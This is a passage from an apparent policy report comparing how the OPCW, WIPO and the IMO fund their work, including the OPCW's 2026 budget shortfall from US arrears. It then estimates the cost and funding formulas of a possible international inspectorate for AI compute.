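To reach zero nominal growth for 2021, OPCW (2020) left some travel costs for inspections and assistance to members out of the regular budget altogether. The pandemic had reduced travel, which made the exclusion easier to justify than it would have been in 2019.

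Donors paid for nearly all of the construction of the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened outside The Hague in 2023, but the OPCW has to run it every year. The centre replaced an ageing laboratory and gave inspectors somewhere to practise. In the year to November 2025, it hosted 840 of the 2,881 days of training that the OPCW gave or took part in.

Syria is the largest of the new tasks. The OPCW had reported for years that Syria's original declaration was inaccurate and incomplete, and the fall of the Assad government allowed its inspectors to investigate. In 2025 they visited 19 sites, including 15 suspected locations that Syria had never declared, and they have kept a continuous presence in the country since October 2025. The budget for 2026 and 2027 leaves most of the cost to voluntary contributions. Members put €438,498 of late dues from earlier years into a special fund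 for Syria and stated that this set no precedent.

The OPCW has also sent three technical missions to Ukraine, and its designated laboratories confirmed riot control agent in samples from the front. Donors gave €6.5 million to a separate fund for training and equipping Ukrainians, and the agency had spent €3.1 million of it by November 2025.

Routine inspections of the chemical industry have not returned to their former level. In 2014, members set a target of 241 inspections a year. The agency cut the number during the pandemic, planned 200 for 2025, and has approval for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 factories are open to inspection, so even at 241 a year inspectors would visit the average site about once in twenty years, though they visit the most sensitive sites far more often.

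India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) welcomed zero nominal growth but objected to doing only 210 inspections. A government can hold both positions if it thinks the agency can find savings elsewhere, as Belgium thought about the IAEA in 1985. The budget added two posts, one for AI and data science and one for biochemistry, so the Secretariat was already moving money from one kind of work to another.

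### The missing quarter of 2026

The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2025) backed the freeze, a zero nominal growth budget "that advances the OPCW's core mission". The United States then failed to pay most or all of its share of that budget.

The OPCW was already short of cash. Members owe their dues at the beginning of the year, but most pay late, and in October 2025 the agency used up its whole Working Capital Fund. Payments at the end of that month kept the agency running until December. The fund has a target of €8–9 million and lasts about five weeks at best.

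In July 2026 the OPCW's independent financial advisers warned that it might have to start cancelling or postponing inspections by mid-August, which they called an "unprecedented circumstance". *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reprinted a September letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio from the chemical weapons scholar Gregory Koblentz and 18 other experts, who put the unpaid American dues at $17 million, about a fifth of the OPCW's budget. A month later, in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) argued that the halt in American funding was endangering the OPCW's work in Syria. Inspectors had confirmed the discovery of dozens of Assad-era weapons there in May, and by September Syria had destroyed just over half of them under their supervision.

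On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that the agency was in a "precarious situation". Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters that a quarter of the €83 million budget was missing, largely because of the United States. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) gave the unpaid sum as about €20 million. At the exchange rate Reuters used, the $17 million owed by the United States is about €15.5 million, or roughly three-quarters of the unpaid sum.

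Dallafior ordered a pause in operations from 1 December so that the Secretariat could take stock and revise its plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that, if the arrears did not arrive very soon, the agency would have to suspend its planned operations from 1 January to avoid defaulting on its obligations. The missing quarter equals three months' spending, more than twice what the reserve can cover.

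The freeze did not cause this crisis. If members had approved an OPCW budget 20% larger, the United States would have owed 20% more and the shortfall would have been bigger. But the freeze left the agency with less to cut before it reached inspections, and it saved the United States very little. A 2% price adjustment for 2026 would have added about €1.6 million to members' total dues and at most about €350,000 to the American share, which is less than a fortieth of the American arrears.

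The possessor-pays rule could not help either, since it brings in only €0.25 million. The convention's penalty, the loss of a vote, does not help because it applies only when a member owes at least two full years of dues.

### WIPO: the applicant pays

WIPO would lose little money if the United States stopped paying its dues. In *US 2019 Budget Proposal Shows Stable Funding For WIPO, WTO, WHO, ITU*, the journalist William New (2018) put them at about $1.17 million a year and called them "almost symbolic". Congress had earlier withheld part of this sum because of concern about how the agency treated whistleblowers.

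Fees paid by companies, universities and inventors bring in more than nine-tenths of WIPO's revenue, and members' dues supply about 4%. About three-quarters of the total comes from patents. Someone who wants patents in several countries can file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty instead of starting separately in each country. WIPO charges a basic fee of 1,330 Swiss francs for this, with a discount for filing electronically. It also charges for international trademark and design registrations.

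WIPO's income therefore rises with its workload. International patent applications grew from about 123,000 in 2004 to 214,000 in 2014 and 274,000 in 2024, or by 5.7% a year in the first decade and 2.5% in the second. WIPO could process more applications each year without asking any government for higher dues.

WIPO's membership dues have stayed flat for more than two decades. Each member belongs to a class that pays a fixed number of units, from 25 down to one thirty-second, and the value of the unit has not changed. This is a pure case of zero nominal growth, but it has done WIPO little harm because the organization also collects fees from patent applicants. American applicants filed about 54,000 international applications in 2024 and, even after discounts, must have paid roughly fifty times as much in fees as their government paid in dues.

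Members still decide what WIPO may spend. The Secretariat proposes a two-year budget, a committee of member states reviews it, and the Assemblies, in which all members sit, adopt it, usually by consensus, so any member can hold up agreement. In autumn 2013, for example, the Assemblies ended without a budget for the next two years, partly because of a dispute over where WIPO should open offices, and adopted one only at an extra session in December. If they had not, WIPO's treaties would have kept the budget at its previous level, so a member that blocks the budget can freeze it for a while but can't shut the agency down.

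WIPO's members have also agreed to let spending follow the workload. The financial rules allow the Director General to raise or lower the approved budget as the number of applications changes, using formulas that members approved in advance. Governments keep control over how much each additional application should cost and don't have to reopen the whole budget when more arrive. The IAEA's regular budget has no similar arrangement.

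WIPO's funding is vulnerable because it depends on demand for patents. Patent filings fell by about 4.5% in 2009, after the financial crisis. Applicants from China, the United States and Japan file more than 60% of the total, so a dispute with one of those countries could cost WIPO much more than unpaid dues would. WIPO can get through bad years because it usually runs a surplus and keeps reserves.

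Fees also create arguments about who pays for what. Patent applicants finance much of WIPO's work on copyright and its assistance to developing countries. Companies can reasonably ask why the fee isn't lower, and developing countries can reply that the patent system should benefit them too. Members set the basic fee and have not raised it since 2008. It has lost little value only because Swiss inflation has been low.

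WIPO can charge fees because applicants want what it sells. A chemical company gets no comparable benefit from an inspection and would not buy one, so an inspectorate can charge similar fees only if a treaty or national law makes them compulsory.

### IMO: the flag pays

The IMO uses a measure of activity to divide its budget among its members, but not to set the size of that budget. Every member pays a basic amount that depends on its ability to pay, and most of the rest of its contribution depends on the tonnage of ships registered under its flag. The largest contributors are therefore Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, whose registries together hold more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

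Governments decide the size of the IMO's budget, which is now roughly £40 million a year. The Secretary-General proposes a budget, an elected Council reviews it, and the Assembly of all members adopts it every two years. The IMO also sells its rule books and manuals, and the proceeds help pay for technical assistance to poorer members.

If the world's fleet doubled and the Assembly kept the budget flat, the IMO would receive no more money and member states would pay half as much per ton. The fleet's carrying capacity has roughly tripled since 2000. A state whose fleet grows faster than the rest of the world's pays more even when the budget doesn't rise, so it has an extra reason to resist an increase.

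The world fleet totals about 1.5 billion gross tons, so a charge of less than three pence a ton covers the whole budget. The flag state of a 100,000-ton ship pays under £3,000 a year, which the registry can easily recover from the owner.

Because contributions are based on tonnage, the large payers of the Geneva Group also have less money at stake in the IMO, and countries with large ship registries have more. The United States has a large economy but a small merchant fleet, so it pays a much smaller share at the IMO than at the IAEA. That may help explain why it voted for the IMO's 1982–83 budget but abstained on the ILO's.

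The weak point of this system is that shipowners can choose their flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept ships owned elsewhere, often in Greece, Japan or China. Private companies based in Virginia manage the Liberian and Marshallese registries. The state that pays the dues may therefore have little connection to the ship beyond its flag, and the owner can move to another registry if the fees or rules become inconvenient. A registry that enforces rules strictly risks losing ships and income, but port inspections give it some reason to maintain standards, since ports stop badly run ships more often.

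The registries also have a good deal of influence over rules that affect their customers. This influence comes mostly from their ships, since an IMO treaty often takes effect only when states with a set share of the world's tonnage have accepted it. A state's vote in the Assembly does not depend on the dues it pays.

The IMO can manage with a small budget because it does not inspect ships. Flag states are responsible for inspections, and most delegate much of the work to classification societies, private bodies that survey ships for a fee from the owner. Fee income grows with the fleet, as WIPO's income does with patents. But the owner chooses the surveyor, and a society that is too strict can lose the business. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta, broke up off Brittany with a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA. French courts later held RINA partly responsible.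 States possessing chemical weapons also paid for their OPCW inspections, but they could not choose another inspectorate.

The IMO has a stricter rule on arrears than the two weapons inspectorates. A member more than a year late in paying loses its vote unless the Assembly waives the penalty.

### The same growth under each rule

The coverage formula shows how much these differences matter. Suppose each agency's workload grows 5% a year for ten years, dues rise only with prices, fees keep up with prices, and efficiency does not improve. Suppose also that possessor states pay half of an inspectorate's costs at the start, which is a generous assumption.

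| How the agency raises money | Income after ten years (start = 100) | Workload | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues only, shared by ability to pay (IAEA) | 100 | 163 | 61% |
| Dues only, shared by tonnage (IMO) | 100 | 163 | 61% |
| Half dues, half payments from inspected states (OPCW rule) | 131 | 163 | 81% |
| Fees for each application (WIPO) | 163 | 163 | 100% |

Sharing dues by tonnage gives the same coverage as sharing them by national income, because neither changes the total budget. It may be fairer, and it could make a larger budget easier to pass if the states with the most activity also want the most verification. The IMO's experience is not much of a guide, since its work does not grow in proportion to the fleet.

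The figure for fees holds only if members let the agency spend what it collects. WIPO's members mostly do, through agreed formulas, but if the members of a similar body capped its spending, it would accumulate a surplus while its coverage fell.

The table also assumes that everyone pays. If the largest payer in a dues-only system supplies 22% of the money and stops paying, the agency loses 22% of its income at once. Under the half-and-half arrangement it loses 11% of its starting income, provided that the state is not also under inspection. The United States would not have met that condition in the case of the OPCW's stockpiles, because it was both the largest payer of dues and one of the two largest possessors.

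## Paying for the verification of AI compute

No international body inspects AI computing, but several groups of researchers have described what one would do. They want governments to limit the most advanced AI because they fear it could escape human control or help people make weapons. Most of their proposals focus on compute, the processing power of the specialized chips that AI needs. An inspectorate would keep an inventory of the world's advanced chips, inspect the large data centres that house them, and check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run (the long calculation that produces a new AI model).

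The first two jobs resemble nuclear safeguards. The third is harder because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or ranking advertisements.

### What the proposals ask for

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some models available in 2025 had already passed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in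 a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, are less concerned with what the rules should be than with how to check them. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own:

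- security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip does
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, so that inspectors can compare it with what the operator declared
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The last three need little preparation, but the first three need a good deal of research, and many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one design for a device of the second kind, but it is still only a schematic.

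Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, while most other methods needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable today, but says that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. An AI inspectorate would therefore begin by relying on people, and a flat budget puts pressure on salaries first.

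Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They found that most of the proposed measures are for checking compliance at known sites, and fewer are for finding hidden ones. They assessed the measures' technical feasibility but not the legal, commercial and diplomatic problems.

### What it might cost

The proposals cover methods in much more detail than staff or money. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that inspecting advanced chips would cost less than the IAEA's inspections or roughly the same, where "roughly the same" means anything up to ten times as much. The estimate covers only inspections, not the cost of developing methods.

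One reason for the low estimate is that there are few places to inspect. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres in 2023 ranged from 100 to 1,000, and not all of them held advanced AI chips.

Another reason is that inspectors can check a sample. They would pick chips at random from an operator's declared list and ask to see each one. The number they need to check is

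*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

where *p* is the chance of catching a violation, *N* is the number of chips, and *M* is the number that would have to be missing for a serious violation. The 2023 paper assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist, and a violation that needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detection would then take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. For comparison, the paper's rough estimate is that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year, besides 25,000 seals.

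Using the real stock of chips gives much smaller numbers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power had been sold by the end of 2025. If each H100-equivalent is counted as one chip, inspectors would need to check only about 4,600 a year to have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing.

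That result depends heavily on how many chips a violation needs and how long it takes. About 1,000 H100s running at half their top speed would take about 23 days to pass the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. To notice 1,000 missing chips in time, inspectors would need to check 46,000 chips every month. That is about 550,000 checks a year, several times as many as the IAEA does.

Counting chips also does not show what they are doing. Until monitoring devices are ready, inspectors would probably have to stay on site. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten staff, so covering all 99 large AI data centres in Epoch AI's data would take about 1,000 people. If each cost €150,000 a year including travel and support, the total would be €150 million, almost exactly what the IAEA's regular budget provides for carrying out safeguards in 2026. The IAEA spends less than half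 of that money on its inspection divisions and the rest on equipment, computing and analysis. If an AI inspectorate divided its budget the same way, it would cost about €325 million a year. The staffing and cost figures are guesses, so the true total could easily be half or double this.

The industry could easily afford such a sum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, the 99 sites, which have 15.7 gigawatts, cost roughly $690 billion to build, and the inspectorate's yearly budget would be about 0.05% of that. But finance ministries would compare the inspectorate's budget with those of other agencies, and it would be nearly three-quarters of the IAEA's regular budget.

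### How fast the work would grow

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported slightly slower growth in November 2026, with capacity up 2.6-fold in a year. Manufacturers' quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

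Nuclear material under safeguards grew by almost 9% a year between 1989 and 1996, and the IAEA struggled to keep up. If AI compute triples in a year and the verification budget has zero real growth, the cost of verifying each unit must fall by 67% for the same share of compute to be verified. If the cost falls by only 5%, about the reduction the IAEA achieved per significant quantity in those years, that share drops by 65%.

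The result depends on what the inspectorate counts. The table uses the coverage formula with zero real growth and a 5% yearly fall in unit costs:

| Unit of work | Yearly growth | Fall in unit cost needed each year | Coverage after one year | Coverage after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, at the 2025 rate | 200% | 67% | 35% | 4% |
| Compute, at the 2026 rate | 160% | 62% | 40% | 7% |
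| Chips, if their number grows with spending | 70% | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Sites, high estimate | 50% | 33% | 70% | 35% |
| Sites, low estimate | 15% | 13% | 92% | 77% |

The number of chips grows more slowly than compute because each new generation is more powerful. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google, for example, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the compute they provided doubled. The 70% in the table is the yearly growth in spending by the largest cloud companies. It probably overstates the growth in the number of chips, because newer chips tend to cost more.

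Growth in the number of sites is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026 and now covers 99, but some of that increase comes from wider research. The low estimate comes from a market analyst's claim, cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, that the number of large data centres of all kinds had doubled in five years. The high estimate is based on Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026), which counted 84 new proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026. If proposals continued at that rate and a third went ahead, they would add 56 sites a year. That is just over half the number Epoch AI covers, but its list is incomplete, so annual growth of 50% is probably too high.

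The number of sites grows much more slowly than total compute because each new site holds more. In August 2024 the largest AI data center held about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, now holds 1,475,000. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months.

The costs of different inspection tasks scale with different units. Guarding the doors and watching the cameras cost about as much at a huge site as at a large one, so the number of sites is a fair measure of that work. Sampling chips at a single site also stays cheap as the site grows. To notice 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would need to check about 17 at a site with 80,000 chips and about 340 at Colossus 2.

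The cost of checking what the chips did grows with the amount of compute. One method is to rerun a small part of the declared work in a secure data centre and see whether the results match. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks likely, rerunning a thousandth of their work would take 16,000 H100s. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, these would cost $500 million, about as much as the IAEA's yearly regular budget. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which cuts the cost of rerunning a given amount of work by about 23% a year. That cost would need to fall by 67% a year for a budget with zero real growth to keep up with the growth in compute.

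Governments and inspectors will probably disagree about which unit to measure the inspectors' work in. If compute has tripled but the number of sites has hardly changed, a government that wants a small budget can cite the sites and the inspectorate can cite the compute, and both will be correct. The IAEA had the same trouble with significant quantities, a unit that overstated its work.

The significant quantity stayed the same, but the compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If that continued while compute also tripled each year, the number of potential violations in the world's stock of chips would grow ninefold a year, and the 4,600 checks above would become about 3.4 million in three years. This is one reason the draft treaty would also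 restrict research on AI algorithms, which is much more controversial than counting chips.

An AI agreement could also slow the growth of the inspectorate's work by capping chip production, as two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would do. The IAEA's members never had the option of capping reactors, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects each country's right to build them. If an AI agreement froze the inspection budget without limiting chip production, inspections would fall behind almost at once.

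### Are chips easier to inspect than nuclear material?

An AI inspectorate can reasonably be expected to have lower unit costs than the IAEA, partly because its work would be much more concentrated. In September 2026, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, whereas IAEA inspectors cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so inspectors would spend most of their time in one country.

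New chips are also easy to track, because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the special memory these processors need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

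Rapid growth in the stock of AI chips helps verification in one way. If the stock triples each year, today's chips will make up at most 11% of the total in two years. Monitoring features built into every new chip would soon cover about 89% of the world's compute without changes to the old ones. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. At 11% of the stock, the old chips would still amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, and a small fraction of them would be enough for a secret project.

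Software is the best hope for cutting unit costs by two-thirds a year. Once a chip can report reliably on its own work, monitoring a million chips should cost little more than monitoring a hundred thousand. Remote monitoring disappointed the IAEA in the 1990s partly because people had to analyse the data, and AI tools could now do much of that. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for instance, that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate other models without revealing their secrets. The United States and China would both have to trust that system, even though a company from one of the two countries would probably have built it.

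The main difficulty is that these savings depend on technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that clever states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought that one kind of secure add-on processor could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips, but that most other methods would take longer. The inspectorate would have to pay for the research and for inspectors before it saved anything. The IAEA's plan for cost neutrality also assumed that spending would come before savings, and the savings came late.

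AI hardware also keeps changing, while uranium has the same properties it had in 1970. Epoch AI's database lists more than 180 AI chips, and the leading manufacturers release new ones every year or two. Inspectors would have to learn how each chip works and how someone might tamper with it.

Small sites are the other weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run. The 86 sites hold 44% of compute. If the total stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, the rest would fill about 1,100 sites of 10,000 each or 11,000 sites of 1,000 each. An inspectorate that covered only the largest sites could be quite small, but under the draft treaty's 16-chip rule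 it would need to be many times the size of the IAEA's.

Some chips are already hard to trace. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports, a gap that is consistent with smuggling.

AI compute is probably cheaper to inspect than nuclear material at large sites and more expensive elsewhere. The timing of the costs would also be awkward, because the inspectorate would need the most staff in its first years, when the stock of chips was growing fastest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data centre inspections as a long-term goal, focused on the largest clusters, and notes that the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree its model for inspections.

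### Tying the budget to compute

The most direct remedy for a flat budget is a formula that raises it automatically when the work increases. WIPO already adjusts its spending to the number of applications. But a budget proportional to declared compute would be far too generous. If compute tripled every year, a €325 million budget would reach €8.8 billion after three years, though the number of sites to guard might only have doubled.

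A better formula would treat the parts of the job separately. Suppose that 30% of the first budget pays for fixed costs like headquarters, 50% follows the number of sites, and 20% follows compute, with the last part reduced by 23% a year as computing gets cheaper. If sites grow 50% a year and compute triples, the budget would change as follows:

| Budget rule, starting from 100 | After one year | After three years |
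|---|---|---|
| Zero real growth | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed formula | 151 | 445 |
| Full index to compute | 300 | 2,700 |

If the formula matched the true costs, a flat budget would cover only 22% of the work after three years. But in the cases above, no UN agency's regular budget has grown by half in a year. The IAEA's largest annual increase under its 2003 agreement was 6.1%.

The United States and China could refuse to adopt such a formula in the first place. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, so each would presumably have a veto. The rule for what happens when members disagree therefore matters as much as the formula. At WIPO, the old budget continues if members cannot agree on a new one, so a state can freeze the budget by blocking agreement. If the formula stayed in force instead, blocking agreement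 would not stop the budget from growing. Either country could still pay late under any formula.

China could also fairly object to a scale like the UN's, under which it would pay nearly as much as the United States, although the United States has received about seven times as much compute. If members paid in proportion to their compute, much as IMO members pay by shipping tonnage, the United States would pay about 72% of the budget. Congress has fought for decades to keep the American share of UN budgets at a quarter or less. The two governments would probably have to negotiate a share between the results of these two formulas.

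The payers can also rightly object that an automatically rising budget puts no pressure on managers to economize. A formula should therefore include a yearly efficiency target, like the 23% above, that members can tighten when the methods improve.

Another objection is that tying funding to declared compute gives states a reason to declare less. The sums are too small for this to matter much. A €325 million budget divided among 20 million H100-equivalents is about €16 per year for each, and the chips cost around $31,000. A government that hides chips will do so for military or commercial reasons. In addition, if members share the total by ability to pay, a state that declares more chips pays only part of the increase.

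### Charging the industry

An inspectorate could instead collect fees from the companies that make or operate the chips, much as possessor states paid for chemical weapons inspections and applicants pay WIPO. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a levy of 0.04% would raise about $400 million, enough to fund the whole inspectorate.

The basis of the fee makes a big difference. Spending grows about 70% a year, so a levy on spending would grow at the same rate. If compute tripled and unit costs fell 5%, the levy would leave coverage at 60% after one year, compared with 35% under zero real growth. A fee for each unit of compute would keep coverage level. A yearly fee on chips in use would also be safer for the inspectorate than a single payment at sale, because sales might slump while chips already sold still needed inspection.

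Fees would be easy to collect because there are few companies to bill. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI compute, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

But the same concentration would make the fees easy to stop. All five are American companies, and if Congress forbade them to pay, the inspectorate would lose about 71% of its fee income at once. Under ordinary dues it would lose only the American share, a quarter of the total. China has less money at stake but could refuse to let a foreign body bill its companies. It would probably also object to collecting the fee at TSMC's factories if that meant treating Taiwan as a party to the agreement.

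The inspectorate might have a way to enforce payment that the IAEA has never had. Some proposals include chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, and the inspectorate could withhold the licence from an operator that had not paid. Governments would worry about giving an international body the power to shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, with safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any action.

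Companies could fairly complain that they would pay most of the bill and have no vote on it. Many would also be paying for inspections of work that nobody is worried about. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran recommendation systems and the like. Exempting harmless work would be fairer, but it would give operators a reason to misdescribe what they do. A lower rate for sites that accept on-chip monitoring would be a better compromise, since those sites should also cost less to inspect.

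The inspectorate could also end up with more money than it needs if fee income grows much faster than its work. Members could approve spending separately, as WIPO's do, and lower the fee when reserves pass a set level. The inspectorate would have to choose who inspects each site, because letting operators choose would create the same weakness as in shipping, where owners choose the classification societies that certify their ships.

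### Separate budgets for inspection and assistance

Most countries have few or no large AI data centres, so they will want something in return for joining. Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an agency that would promote access and the sharing of benefits as well as carry out inspections. This is the IAEA's old bargain, and it could produce the same one-for-one balance. That would make it very difficult to raise the inspection budget while compute grows so fast.

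Separate budgets for inspection and assistance, each with its own formula and vote, would allow members to pay for more inspectors without doubling the cost. But governments could still link the two. China negotiates alongside the developing countries at the UN, and it could refuse to approve the inspection budget until assistance was funded. The United States could pay for inspection and neglect assistance, leaving the countries waiting for help with little reason to admit inspectors when another government suspected a hidden site.

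Poorer members would fairly object that separating verification funding from assistance takes away their leverage, which they needed when donors underpaid the IAEA's technical cooperation fund. An AI agency could give assistance a fixed share of its fee income. This would restore the link, as the payers would point out, but at a rate they had agreed in advance. The IAEA's 2003 package suggests that members would accept a rate well below one dollar of assistance for each dollar of verification.

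### Automatic price adjustments and regular reviews

An automatic price adjustment would have prevented the IAEA's freeze for 2026 and 2027. Members would receive a budget that already included expected inflation and would need a two-thirds vote to take it out. The adjustment would add 2% to 4% a year, so it would make little difference while compute was tripling. It would matter more if growth later slowed and the inspectorate's work became steady, because governments find it easy to justify freezing budgets for steady work.

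Choosing an index would be difficult. If the adjustment followed the agency's own salaries, managers would have little reason to hold them down, and the large contributors could fairly object. Consumer prices would probably understate the cost of the AI chip specialists the inspectorate most needs, who can earn far more in the industry. In 2025 Meta offered top AI researchers what Epoch AI calls enormous pay packages. One answer is to use UN pay scales for most staff and consumer prices for non-staff costs. Members would then openly approve a separate allowance for a small number of specialists.

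None of this would help with late dues. An adjustment raises what members owe, but the United States or China could still wait until December to pay it, or not pay at all.

Formulas also need frequent correction. Under the IAEA's two-year cycle, the estimates behind a budget are almost three years old by its last months. If the stock of compute triples every year, it would by then be about 25 times as large as when the Secretariat drafted the budget. An AI inspectorate would need to review its formula every year, using counts of sites and compute from the previous few months.

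Reviews would work only if the inspectorate kept good records of what each task cost, starting from its first inspections. The IAEA's reviewers lacked such records in 2004. The inspectorate should also publish how many of its inspection goals it met, so that outsiders could tell a real saving from a thinner inspection. Worldwide totals would not reveal trade secrets, though operators will say that publishing the figures might.

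Large payers could reasonably refuse to commit to a permanent funding formula, because nobody knows how well the monitoring technology will work and a formula written before the first inspection will almost certainly be wrong. They might ask for it to expire after five years unless members renew it. That would give the United States and China a new veto every five years, which either could use to demand weaker inspections. Members could limit the damage by agreeing that the budget reverts to zero real growth, rather than to nothing, if the formula expires. Even so, if compute were still tripling every year, the fallback would cut coverage by about 65% after one year. Governments that want inspection would then have a strong incentive to settle, and any government that doesn't would have a reason to hold out.
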